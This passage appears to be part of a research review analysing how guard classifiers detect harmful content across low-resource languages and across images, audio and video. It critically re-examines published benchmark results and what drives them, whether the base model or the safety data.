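In NVIDIA's tests of untrained models, Gemma 3 27B, whose pretraining covers about 140 languages, scored 82.0 on prompts and 79.3 on responses. Gemma 2, its predecessor of the same size, scored 82.8 and 83.0. Wider language coverage brought no gain in the nine languages tested, though these are not the languages for which Google would have needed to widen it. Size did help, and the untrained Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.6 and 83.6. That is still slightly below V3, which has a fiftieth of the parameters but was trained on data labelled in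 the same way as the test.

*SEALGuard* (2025) is the most extreme example of gains from safety data. It tested SeaLLM, a family of models built for Southeast Asian languages, in English and nine languages of the region, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Without safety training, the 7B version caught 15% of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on 14,800 prompts in the ten languages, it caught 97%, and its F1 rose from 26 to 98. A 1.5B version reached an F1 of 97 with the same data, so model size made almost no difference once the safety data covered every language.

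Those scores are probably inflated. In both training and testing, the harmless prompts all come from one dataset of ordinary instructions and the harmful ones come from other datasets, so a model can do well by learning the style of each source. Balani and Panda's look-alike prompts would be a much harder test, and size might matter more there.

### What kind of safety data helps

*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effects of three kinds of data. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B in English and ten South Asian languages, first on generic harms, then with culturally adapted examples added, and finally with jailbreaks added too. They conclude that each addition brings a measurable improvement, but their figures don't support this. The average F1 scores they give are 86.8, 86.3 and 88.2, so the second is lower than the first. These scores are also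 identical to the final model's scores on three different portions of the test, so they don't compare training sets.

The appendix compares models trained on the three sets and shows no steady gain. Averaged over the 11 languages, F1 on prompts is 85.8 with generic data, 85.4 with cultural data added and 84.6 with all the data. On responses it is 84.4, 83.2 and 83.4. The prompt figures in a summary row, which rise from 82.0 to 84.6, don't seem comparable, because the last is an average of the language scores and the first evidently isn't. Unless the test material also changed between versions, the extra kinds of data did not help overall. They may still have helped with the harms they were meant for, which an overall average would hide.

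Results in the same appendix suggest that sharing data between languages adds little when each language has enough of its own. Models trained on generic data in a single language averaged 85.0 on prompts, less than a point below the model trained on all 11 languages. Each language had about 25,000 training examples in the full dataset, far more than exist in most languages.

Bramhecha and colleagues also compared IndicGuard with NVIDIA's V3, whose safety data includes Hindi but none of the other nine South Asian languages. On prompts, V3 scored 86.0 in English and averaged 81.3 in those nine languages, a gap of 4.7 points. IndicGuard, which was trained on all nine, scored 89.1 and 87.9, a gap of 1.2. The two differ in base model as well as safety data, and the test comes from the same source as IndicGuard's training data. But IndicGuard's base model has half as many parameters as V3's, so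 size is unlikely to explain its smaller gap.

### New data on an old base model

If the gain comes from safety data, an old base model with good data should beat a newer one. Verma and colleagues seem to have found such a case. Meta built the original Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B, and NVIDIA trained it further on an English safety dataset to make AegisGuard Defensive. AegisGuard Defensive averaged 80.6% accuracy on six multilingual tests, compared with 49.1% for the original Llama Guard and 56.5% for Llama Guard 3, which has a newer base model and multilingual safety data.

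Much of that lead comes from flagging more inputs. Across seven English tests translated into other languages and encodings, AegisGuard Defensive beat Llama Guard 3 by 23 points on the five that contain only harmful prompts and by 3.5 points on the two that also contain harmless text.

The results by type of input are even more telling:

| Accuracy (%) | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
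|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 69.9 | 41.3 | 16.1 |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |

AegisGuard performs about as well as Llama Guard 3 in low-resource languages and much better on encoded messages. English safety data is unlikely to have taught a 7B Llama 2 model to read encodings. A classifier that flagged every encoded message would score about 86% on these tests, because five of the seven test sets are entirely harmful and the other two are each about half harmful. AegisGuard scores 83%, so it probably flags nearly everything it can't read.

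That policy may be sensible for an operator whose users have no reason to send encoded text, but applying it to an unfamiliar language would block that language's speakers.

The advantage shrinks further when measured by F1, which penalizes false positives. On the PolyGuard prompts, Kumar and colleagues measured F1 scores of 66.5 for AegisGuard Defensive and 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. On OpenAI's moderation test, AegisGuard, which has the older base model, had the wider language gap. Its score fell from 71.1 in English to 59.2 in translation, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 78.7 to 74.0.

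Better English data on an unchanged base made AegisGuard better at telling safe content from unsafe, which accounts for some of its improvement. NVIDIA's permissive version, which treats borderline content as safe, averaged 73% on the two mixed sets, compared with 64% for the first Llama Guard and 67% for Llama Guard 3. However, both sets are collections of toxic comments, which suit NVIDIA's policy better than Meta's. Llama Guard 4 has a newer base, but its results outside English got worse.

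### Languages missing from the safety data

A base model's contribution should be easiest to detect in languages that the safety data leaves out. The Qwen team attributes its average for the 30 other languages on RTP-LX to the "multilingual foundation" of Qwen3. The mix of languages in its training data allows a rough check of this claim. Chinese makes up 26.6% of the samples, English 21.9%, Korean 9.9%, and Indonesian and Russian 5.4% each. Japanese and Arabic make up just under 5% each, and German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai between 2.5% and 3% each.

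If the originals were in Chinese and English, the team translated them into the 11 other named languages and 4 unnamed ones. German, Portuguese and Thai are among the 30 languages, and the 4 unnamed ones may be too, so at most about 7 of the 30 had substantial safety data. No language that the team reports separately scores above 92.1. Even if all 7 scored 92.1, the other 23 would have to average about 81 to produce the overall 83.9.

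So the transfer does occur. The amount of data per language also seems to matter little beyond a certain point, since Korean has more than three times as much data as French but scores 4.6 points lower.

The transfer is harder to credit to Qwen3 in particular. The team didn't train another base model on the same data, and NVIDIA's experiments show that Llama 3.1 can also transfer widely from safety data in a few languages. The closest comparison is PolyGuard built on Qwen2.5 7B, a previous-generation model for which Alibaba lists 29 languages, compared with 119 for Qwen3. PolyGuard scored 78.6 on the same 30 languages, 5 points below Qwen3Guard-8B and about level with the 4B version. But its safety data was different and covered more of those languages, so the 5-point gap could understate or overstate what Qwen3 added.

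Verma and colleagues went further by fine-tuning two existing guard models on the 37 languages and encodings they had used for *OMNIGUARD*, their activation classifier. They tested all three systems on the remaining 24 languages and 12 encodings:

| Classifier | Base model | Average accuracy | Harmful-only sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B | 37.1% | 30.5% | 53.7% |
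| PolyGuard, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B | 75.1% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| *OMNIGUARD* | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.9% | 85.8% | 72.1% |

The ranking follows the size of the base model, as the inheritance view predicts. But *OMNIGUARD* reads a middle-to-late layer, while DuoGuard and PolyGuard are complete fine-tuned models. Those two also had earlier safety training, DuoGuard in 4 languages and PolyGuard in 17 with 1.91 million samples. The averages also combine natural languages with encodings, which are a different problem.

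*OMNIGUARD* also loses its lead over PolyGuard on the two mixed sets, trailing it by a point. A base model with ten times as many parameters did not visibly help distinguish harmful text from harmless text. DuoGuard's near-chance accuracy on the same sets suggests that 1B parameters are too few, although its earlier training in only four languages may have contributed.

### The experiment nobody has run

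Existing studies that swap the base model compare models of different sizes, or models of similar size from different developers. None varies how multilingual the base is while holding its size and the safety data fixed, and reports results for languages left out of that data. Nozza came closest by replacing multilingual BERT with XLM-R, but tested older, smaller models on only three well-documented languages. The replacement narrowed one gap and widened another.

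A direct test could use Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which are similar in size and come from the same developer. Researchers would fine-tune both on the same safety data, once in English only and once in four varied languages. They would then test them in two groups of languages, all absent from the safety data: those that Alibaba lists for both models, and those it lists only for Qwen3. With every classifier set to the same false positive rate, the contribution of wider language coverage would be

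(recall of Qwen3 − recall of Qwen2.5 in the newly listed languages) − (the same difference in the languages listed for both).

The subtraction removes general improvements between the two generations, such as better reasoning or more English text. If the inheritance view is right, the result should be large even with English safety data. If the data view is right, it should be close to zero with either dataset. NVIDIA's results suggest a third possibility, that the effect is small with English data and much larger with data in four languages. The explanation would be that the base model has the knowledge but English-only fine-tuning leaves it unused.

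The estimate would probably be somewhat low, since Qwen2.5's training data must have included some text in languages that Alibaba doesn't list. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Bramhecha and colleagues fine-tuned their 4B model on two modest graphics cards, and models twice that size would need only somewhat more. The test set would be harder to build, since it needs harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in dozens of languages, checked by people who speak them.

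## How far does transfer reach into languages with little data?

Ethnologue, the source for Our World in Data's *living languages* indicator, lists more than 7,000 languages in use today. The language lists for Qwen3Guard (119 languages), Gemma 3 (about 140) and Qwen3.5 (201) each include under 3% of them. The lists cover a far larger share of the world's people, because most of the missing languages have few speakers.

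### The text behind a language count

A base model can list a language after training on very little of it. Developers rarely publish the amount of text per language, so researchers estimate it from public web collections. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, a safety dataset for ten African languages, give the amount in one such collection, MADLAD. Six of the ten show the range:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Text in MADLAD (MB) |
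|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 71–106 | 2,400 |
| Hausa | 77 | 630 |
| Shona | 11 | 266 |
| Oromo | 37 | 88 |
| Twi | 9 | 25 |
| Wolof | 5 | 5 |

Wolof has 5 MB of text, enough to fill about ten novels, and Swahili has 480 times as much. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Oromo has more than three times as many speakers as Shona but only a third of the text. The same model can therefore perform very differently on two languages from the same list.

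Language counts for guard models are also inconsistent. A comparison in *CREST* lists 29 languages for DuoGuard, although its developers gave it safety data in only four. Alibaba also lists 29 languages for Qwen2.5, DuoGuard's base model. For PolyGuard, the same comparison lists 17, the number of languages in its safety data.

Researchers disagree about which languages are low-resource. *CREST* treats Swahili as high-resource and Thai as low-resource. Aziz and colleagues, who group languages by their share of a large web crawl, put Thai in the middle group and Swahili in the lowest. One paper's average for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover easier languages than another's.

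### Covering 100 languages from 13

*CREST* offers the most favourable evidence. Its developers fine-tuned XLM-R on about 30,000 labelled safety examples translated into 13 languages, and relied on transfer for the other 87 languages that XLM-R covers. To choose the 13, they translated MultiJail's harmful prompts into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged the activations for each language into a single point. An algorithm then sorted the points into eight clusters of nearby languages, and the developers took one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster.

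On six safety tests, the larger version averaged an F1 (out of 100) of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 languages absent from its safety data, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. A gap of 1.6 points would be remarkable for a model with only about half a billion parameters. The individual tests are less encouraging:

| Larger *CREST* model, F1 | English | Slovenian | Icelandic | Hausa | Thai |
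|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K (all harmful) | 82.8 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| JailbreakBench behaviours (half harmful) | 78.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 (mixed) | 85.2 | 84.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.8 |

Hausa and Thai have the highest scores where every prompt is harmful and the lowest where half are harmless, which suggests that the model flags more prompts in those languages. Flagging every prompt would score 66.7 on the JailbreakBench set. The Thai score is only two points above that, and the smaller version's scores in Hausa and Thai are slightly below it. On the two sets that contain harmless prompts, the average gap between English and the 11 languages is about 4 points. That is still good transfer, but it probably comes with more false alarms for speakers of some languages.

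The non-English tests are also translations, which can make a gap look smaller than it is. All 100 languages were in XLM-R's pretraining text, so the experiment shows that safety training can carry over to languages the base model was pretrained on, but it provides no evidence about the other 6,900 languages.

### Why related languages help

Languages from the same family share vocabulary and grammar, so a boundary that a classifier learns in Hindi should be roughly right for related languages. *CREST* tests this directly. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a model trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one, 86.1 to 85.6.

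Transfer also depends on which language the model is trained on. Across 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent, the Hindi-trained model averaged 85.6 and the Sindhi-trained model 78.0. XLM-R was pretrained on far less Sindhi than Hindi, so it probably learned less from the Sindhi examples that it could apply to other languages. For a developer who can train on only one language per family, the best choice is the one with the most text.

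Transfer between language families works less well, though the loss is sometimes small. In six languages from the Indian cluster, a Chinese-trained model scored 82.7 and a Hindi-trained one 86.3. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained model scored 85.8 and the Hindi-trained one 85.1. In both groups, a model trained on both languages scored about 1.4 points higher than the better single-language model.

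Script matters because it affects how a model splits text into tokens. If a language uses the Latin alphabet, the model can reuse many fragments it learned from English or Spanish. It may break words in a script it has rarely processed into single characters or bytes, which carry little meaning until the model combines them. The *CREST* results are steadier for Galician and Slovenian, which use the Latin alphabet, than for most other languages. Icelandic also uses it but does worse, which the developers attribute to its many word endings, because they break words into more pieces. Transfer doesn't require a shared script, however, since Assamese and Hindi use different ones.

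Results for IndicGuard, the classifier that Bramhecha and colleagues built on Gemma 3 4B, suggest that a close relative is not always enough. They tested it in six languages missing from its safety data:

| Language | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Assamese | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| Maithili | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Sanskrit | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Dogri | 76.9 | 80.5 |
| Konkani | 75.3 | 78.1 |
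| Average of the 11 training languages | 88.0 | 88.5 |

Bramhecha and colleagues report a loss of 4–8%, which they call marginal. That range is about right on average, but performance on prompts drops by nearly 13 points in Konkani and 11 in Dogri.

Konkani scores lower than Assamese, whose closest relative in the training data is Bengali, even though Konkani is closely related to Marathi, a training language, and usually shares its script. The amount of text available for pretraining is a more likely explanation than relatedness. Nepali and Assamese had enough web text to be among XLM-R's 100 languages, but Konkani and Dogri did not. Machine translation is also likely to be worse for Konkani and Dogri, so some of the apparent errors may come from garbled test items.

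### Conflicting evidence from inside the models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they computed the difference between the average activation for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference remains in the other language:

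retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Here r_English and r_other are the two differences. The share is 100% if harm in the other language shifts the activations as far in the English direction as harm in English does, and 0% if it doesn't shift them in that direction at all. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

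Aziz and colleagues also tested Swahili and Amharic, partly in the same model families, and found that harmful prompts in most low-resource languages remain easy to tell from harmless ones. The two findings are partly compatible, because a classifier can work even if harmful content shifts the activations less than it does in English, as long as the shift is large enough compared with the ordinary variation between prompts.

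That can't explain the negative values, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues took their direction from ten languages instead of English alone and often read a different layer. The sparse-autoencoder research described earlier found that English safety features were the least typical, so an English-only direction may be a poor choice for Amharic. The retained share doesn't follow the amount of text either. It is higher in Twi than in Hausa in all three models, although Hausa has 25 times as much text in MADLAD. Weak overlap with the English direction is therefore poor evidence that a model fails to recognize harm in a language.

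A further experiment by Aziz and colleagues tests how far transfer can go without related languages. They trained small activation classifiers on ten high-resource languages plus one of six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala or Yoruba. They then tested each classifier on the low-resource language it had trained on and on the other five:

| Base model | F1, same low-resource language | F1, the other five |
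|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 62.8 |

Most of these languages are unrelated and use different scripts. With Gemma, examples in one language helped almost as much in the others as in their own, while with Llama they helped mostly in their own. The safety data was the same for both models and the models are similar in size, so the difference must come mostly from the base models. This is some of the best support for the inheritance view in low-resource languages, at least for classifiers that read activations.

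### UbuntuGuard's test of local policies

Most of the tests so far started as English prompts about harms familiar in the West. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) instead started with questions from a Google project. The project had asked 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda to write questions likely to draw bad answers from AI systems. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.

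The researchers took a subset of the English questions and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for answering each one in its local context. Two other language models then wrote a pair of short conversations per question, one in which the assistant follows all the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. The guard model receives the rules and a conversation and decides whether the assistant broke any of them.

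In one example, a user asks whether to become a pastor in Nigeria because pastors seem to be rich. The rules forbid presenting the job as a path to quick wealth. The assistant first advises the user to focus on their calling but later remarks that starting a ministry can be lucrative, so the correct label is "violation".

Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into African languages. An automatic scorer rated the test translations, and the researchers dropped any item whose rules or conversation scored below 70 out of 100. That left 2,307 test items in ten languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They tested 15 models in three settings, with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with the rules translated too. The F1 scores were:

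| Model | All English | Conversation translated | Rules also translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard models with fixed categories** | | | |
| NemoGuard-8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NVIDIA Safety Guard V3 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| **Guard models that accept custom rules** | | | |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
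| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| **General-purpose models** | | | |
| Qwen 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

General-purpose models score almost perfectly on the English version, so the rules are clear enough to apply. When everything is translated, even the best model scores 18 points lower.

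The losses may be worse than they look. Each question has one conversation with a violation and one without, so about half the conversations should contain violations. A model that always reported a violation would score about 67, the same as NVIDIA's V3 in the last column and only 5 points below Qwen 8B.

### Does scale protect against weak languages?

Abdullahi and colleagues argue that model size acts as a "multilingual safety buffer", because larger models learn richer representations that languages can share. Their results support this when the rules stay in English. Qwen gains 12 points from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama gains 10 from 8 to 70 billion, although the larger Llama is also a newer version.

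When the rules are translated too, the same steps add less than 2 points and about 7 points. Among the gpt-oss models, the larger versions do worse. The 120B general-purpose model scores 11 points below the 20B one, and the 120B safeguard model scores 26 points below its 20B counterpart. DeepSeek, the largest model, scores highest, but it beats the 20B safeguard model by only 2.3 points despite having more than 30 times as many parameters.

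Weaker knowledge of these languages probably doesn't explain the 120B safeguard model's failure. The model beat the 20B version in both Swahili and Yoruba on OpenAI's general-knowledge test. It also scored well on African-language conversations, at 81.5, until the researchers translated the rules from English. It may be bad at following instructions in these languages, or it may have answered in a form that the scoring software didn't recognize. Until someone checks the answers, we can't conclude much about scale from this result. Operators can largely avoid the problem by writing their rules in English, which gave a better score for 11 of the 15 models, including all the largest ones.

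### Does safety training weaken a model's languages?

The second claim is that general-purpose models beat specialized guard models in African languages because intensive safety training on English patterns makes a model somewhat less flexible. The raw scores seem to show this clearly, since Qwen3Guard scores 41.8 with everything translated and the general-purpose Qwen 8B scores 71.8.

But Qwen3Guard is 34 points behind in English and 30 points behind in African languages. Its fixed categories don't cover exaggerating a pastor's income, so it marks most such conversations as safe in any language. NemoGuard-8B and Llama Guard 3 have the same problem. The benchmark is a poor test of these guard models' language coverage because it mostly measures their performance on a task their developers didn't design them for.

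Guard models that accept custom rules allow a fairer comparison, and they do well. DynaGuard 8B beats the general-purpose Qwen and Llama models of its size and even Qwen 32B. OpenAI's models allow the closest comparison because each safeguard model started from the general-purpose model of the same size. When only the conversation was translated, safety training raised the score by 3.5 points at 20B and 1.2 at 120B. When the rules were translated too, it raised the score by 2.9 points at 20B but lowered it by 12.7 at 120B. Only the last of these four comparisons supports the claim, and it depends on the 120B safeguard model's unexplained score.

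The translations are another weakness of the benchmark. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, checked 20 items apiece. The researchers used these 80 judgments to set the cutoff of 70 and applied it to the other six languages, whose translations no native speaker had checked. Translated rules in Igbo averaged only 43 on the automatic scale. In the end, 98 of 388 Igbo items were kept, and 39 items in Nyanja.

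When everything was translated, error rates averaged 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. This order is plausible, since Swahili has the most text. But the Nyanja figure is very rough, because for a single model, an error rate of 44% on 39 items has a standard error of 8 points.

### General-purpose models on a simpler task

Azime and colleagues avoid the two main weaknesses by asking only for a "safe" or "unsafe" label and involving many more native speakers. They had a language model write realistic scenarios for each country, then two harmful and two harmless prompts for each scenario. Native speakers corrected the machine translations, and three of them labelled each prompt. The test set has about 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages, including Oromo, Twi and Wolof.

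Guard models still did worse than general-purpose ones. Nearly half of them had an average F1 of 53.1 or less in the African languages. This version of F1 averages the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, so random guessing would get about 50. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. Larger models weren't reliably better here either, as ShieldGemma 9B did better than ShieldGemma 27B. Some of the harms, such as plagiarism and political propaganda, may fall outside a guard model's policy, which would again exaggerate the advantage of general-purpose models.

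The best openly available model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that other researchers had trained further on African languages. It averaged 90.6, although it isn't a guard model. This supports the inheritance view, since most of what the researchers added was knowledge of the languages. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same project is a counterexample, because it scored only 41.8 even on English translations of the prompts. Fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and refusals raised that score to 82.0. Language knowledge evidently isn't enough if a small model can't follow the instruction to classify prompts as safe or unsafe.

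The weakness of the guard models matters most when the model they guard is good at the language. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the linguistic quality of several models' answers in the ten languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8 out of 100, so a harmful request in Twi or Wolof would probably get little usable help from it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86. Putting one of the weaker guard models in front of a model like Luna leaves a wide relative gap, because Luna can answer requests that the guard model cannot reliably classify.

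### Harms that depend on local norms

A classifier that handles a language well may still miss content that its speakers consider harmful, because local taboos may be absent from the safety data. Translating more English data is a poor remedy because it often leaves out sensitive local topics such as food, traditions and history, as *SEA-Guard* notes. Some of the missing knowledge can come from the base model. Tasawong and colleagues repeated their test of requests for culturally inappropriate content, this time telling three general-purpose models to consider the relevant country's norms. A Gemma model with extra pretraining on Southeast Asian text gained 7.3 points in the local languages. Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.7 points and GPT-4o lost 1.5, presumably because they had too little knowledge of those norms to apply the instruction.

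## Do multimodal base models close the gap for images, audio and video?

Multimodal base models close much of the gap for speech but less of it for images and video. A spoken request contains the same words as a written one, so a model that recognizes the words can apply what it learned from text. A picture may contain no words, and whether it is harmful may depend on the question that comes with it, so safety training on images still improves results a good deal.

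### How images and sounds enter a language model

A language model's layers process lists of numbers, which can come from images or sound as well as text. In a model with vision, an encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format the model uses for words, and the image then passes through the same layers as the text. An audio encoder does the same with short stretches of sound. Most models treat a video as a series of sampled frames, sometimes with its soundtrack.

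The inheritance view depends on these shared layers. If they represent a photo of a pipe bomb much like a written description of one, a classifier trained on text could classify both as harmful. Verma and colleagues found this kind of similarity in the later layers of one vision model and one speech model.

The encoder also sets limits that safety data can't remove. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels, so small print on a photographed page may become illegible. Video loses more detail. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for text, images, video and audio that was trained on one video frame per second, up to 128 frames. Each frame had at most a thirty-second of the pixels allowed for a still image, so a label that is readable in a photo may be blurred in a video.

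### Visible, written and combined harm

The harm in an image may be visible, as in a photo of a beating. It may be written, as in the photographed note that asks how to poison someone. Or it may arise only when the image and the text are combined. Boyu Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, give the example of a user who types "I want to fly" and attaches a picture of a person on a rooftop. Each part is harmless on its own, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. (Despite its name, *OmniGuard* is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' *OMNIGUARD*. It is a fine-tuned guard model, not an activation classifier.)

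Safety knowledge from text should help most when an image contains harmful writing, because once the model has read the words, the task is the same as with typed text. When the harm is in what the image shows, the model needs a policy on pictures, which text examples rarely supply. For example, a news report can describe a beating in words that any policy would allow, while a photo of the same event may be forbidden. When the harm comes from combining an image with text, the model has to infer a purpose that isn't explicit in either.

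Verma and colleagues tested their activation classifier on six sets of images with accompanying text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that it and two other classifiers caught:

| Test set | Where the harm lies | *OMNIGUARD* | VLMGuard | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Written in the image | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Hades | Typed text | 100% | 98% | 76% |
| SafeBench | Typed text | 92% | 74% | 68% |
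| MM-SafetyBench | Combination | 100% | 92% | 32% |
| VLSBench | Combination | 92% | 75% | 4% |
| RTVLM | Combination | 89% | 94% | 57% |
| Average | | 95.4% | 88.7% | 47.4% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta built in 2024 for conversations about images, did best when the user typed the harmful content. It missed nearly all the harmful examples in VLSBench, where the typed question looks innocent.

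The other two classifiers did much better, but both had trained on the same 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless image-query pairs. VLMGuard is also a small classifier, so most of the lead over Meta's model may come from this data rather than the choice of layer.

The test sets appear to contain only harmful requests, so the results don't measure false positives. The classifier was trained on almost six harmful examples for every harmless one, so it may well flag too much harmless content. However, it caught only 0.4% of images whose harmful text was encoded in base64, so it doesn't flag every image of text.

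### What is behind GuardReasoner-Omni's 92.4

Zhu and colleagues built 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of their guard model on Qwen2.5-Omni, a base model that accepts text, images, audio and video. They collected 181,000 labelled examples and had larger models write a chain of reasoning for each label. They first trained the guard model to reproduce this reasoning before giving its verdict.

They then used reinforcement learning on borderline examples, meaning those where eight sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. The model received half a point for labelling the prompt correctly and half for labelling the response correctly. It lost points for long reasoning only if both labels were right, so the penalty did not discourage long reasoning on examples it got wrong. This shortened the average output from 280 tokens to 177 without reducing accuracy.

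On prompts with images, the 7B version averaged an F1 (out of 100) of 92.4, compared with 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard model for text and images. Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general-purpose model without training as a guard model, scored 47.4. The published average weights each test by its number of items, and three quarters of the items come from two sets of image-and-text pairs. Splitting the average gives a different picture:

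| F1 on prompts | Images alone, 3 tests | Image-and-text pairs, 2 tests | All 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 27.6 | 53.9 | 47.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 78.2 | 97.1 | 92.4 |

On images alone, the new model is less than 3 points better than its predecessor, and it is slightly worse on VLGuard, one of the three tests. The large gain is on the pairs. Part of that gain comes from SPA-VL, where the model scored 99.6, but some of the training data also came from SPA-VL. On HoliSafe, the other set of pairs, which wasn't a source of training data, the score rose from 74.4 to 92.6. This is good evidence of progress on pairs, which users often send.

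The two guard models differ in both base model and safety data, so it isn't clear how much of the progress came from the base model. Model size contributed little, since the 3B version averaged 91.9 on images, half a point less than the 7B.

### How much does a general-purpose model recognize?

Qwen3-Omni's score of 47.4 on images seems to be strong evidence against inheritance. The model scored 76.9 on text prompts with the same instructions, so it can recognize harm in text. It can also process images, but its ability to recognize harm didn't carry over to them.

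The instructions explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the user's request was harmful, and a violent picture without text isn't obviously a request. Qwen3-Omni scored 7.6 on LLaVAGuard, a test made up of such pictures. In the *OmniGuard* paper, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an older and smaller relative, scored 57.3 on a test of the same name without safety fine-tuning, and it also did better on the other two image-only tests. The most likely reason is that the two teams instructed their models differently. Qwen3-Omni's score is therefore a poor measure of what the model can detect, but it shows that an operator can't count on image coverage just because the base model has vision.

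Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested NVIDIA's guard model alongside the unmodified Gemma 3 4B from which they built it. The last column of the table is an average over three English text tests:

| F1 on prompts | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
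| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no safety fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Image scores rose much faster than text scores across the three guard models. The unmodified Gemma beat Meta's first image classifier on both image tests, and beat Llama Guard 4 on one and nearly matched it on the other, despite having about a third as many parameters. A good recent base model can therefore recognize more harm in images than an older one that Meta trained to do so. Part of the difference may come from policy, since Meta's models flag a narrower range of content.

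Safety training then raised Gemma's image scores by 0.15 and 0.11, but its text average by only about 0.05. *OmniGuard* also reports a larger gain on images, with fine-tuning raising Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average F1 by almost 19 points on images and about 11 on text. The base model provides a good deal of image coverage, but safety data adds more on images than on text.

This data is hard to collect. Singh and colleagues point out that pictures of real people and copyrighted works carry licensing restrictions, and that labelling them takes trained reviewers. They tried giving annotators a computer-generated prompt and a description of a suitable picture to find. This was 25–30% slower than supplying real pictures and letting the annotators write the prompts, because matching pictures were hard to find.

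### Training without the tested modality

Better evidence on transfer comes from an experiment in the *OmniGuard* paper. The full training set has over 210,000 examples in text, images, video and audio. The researchers trained four further versions, each without one of these modalities, and tested them on both the missing modality and the others. The table adds the scores of the unmodified 7B base model from elsewhere in the paper:

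| Average F1 | Base model | Safety training without this modality | Safety training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Most of the improvement did not require examples in the tested modality. Adding them raised the score by about 2 points for images and video and made no real difference for audio. The base model's scores may not be exactly comparable with the others, but the gains over it are much larger than the losses from leaving a modality out.

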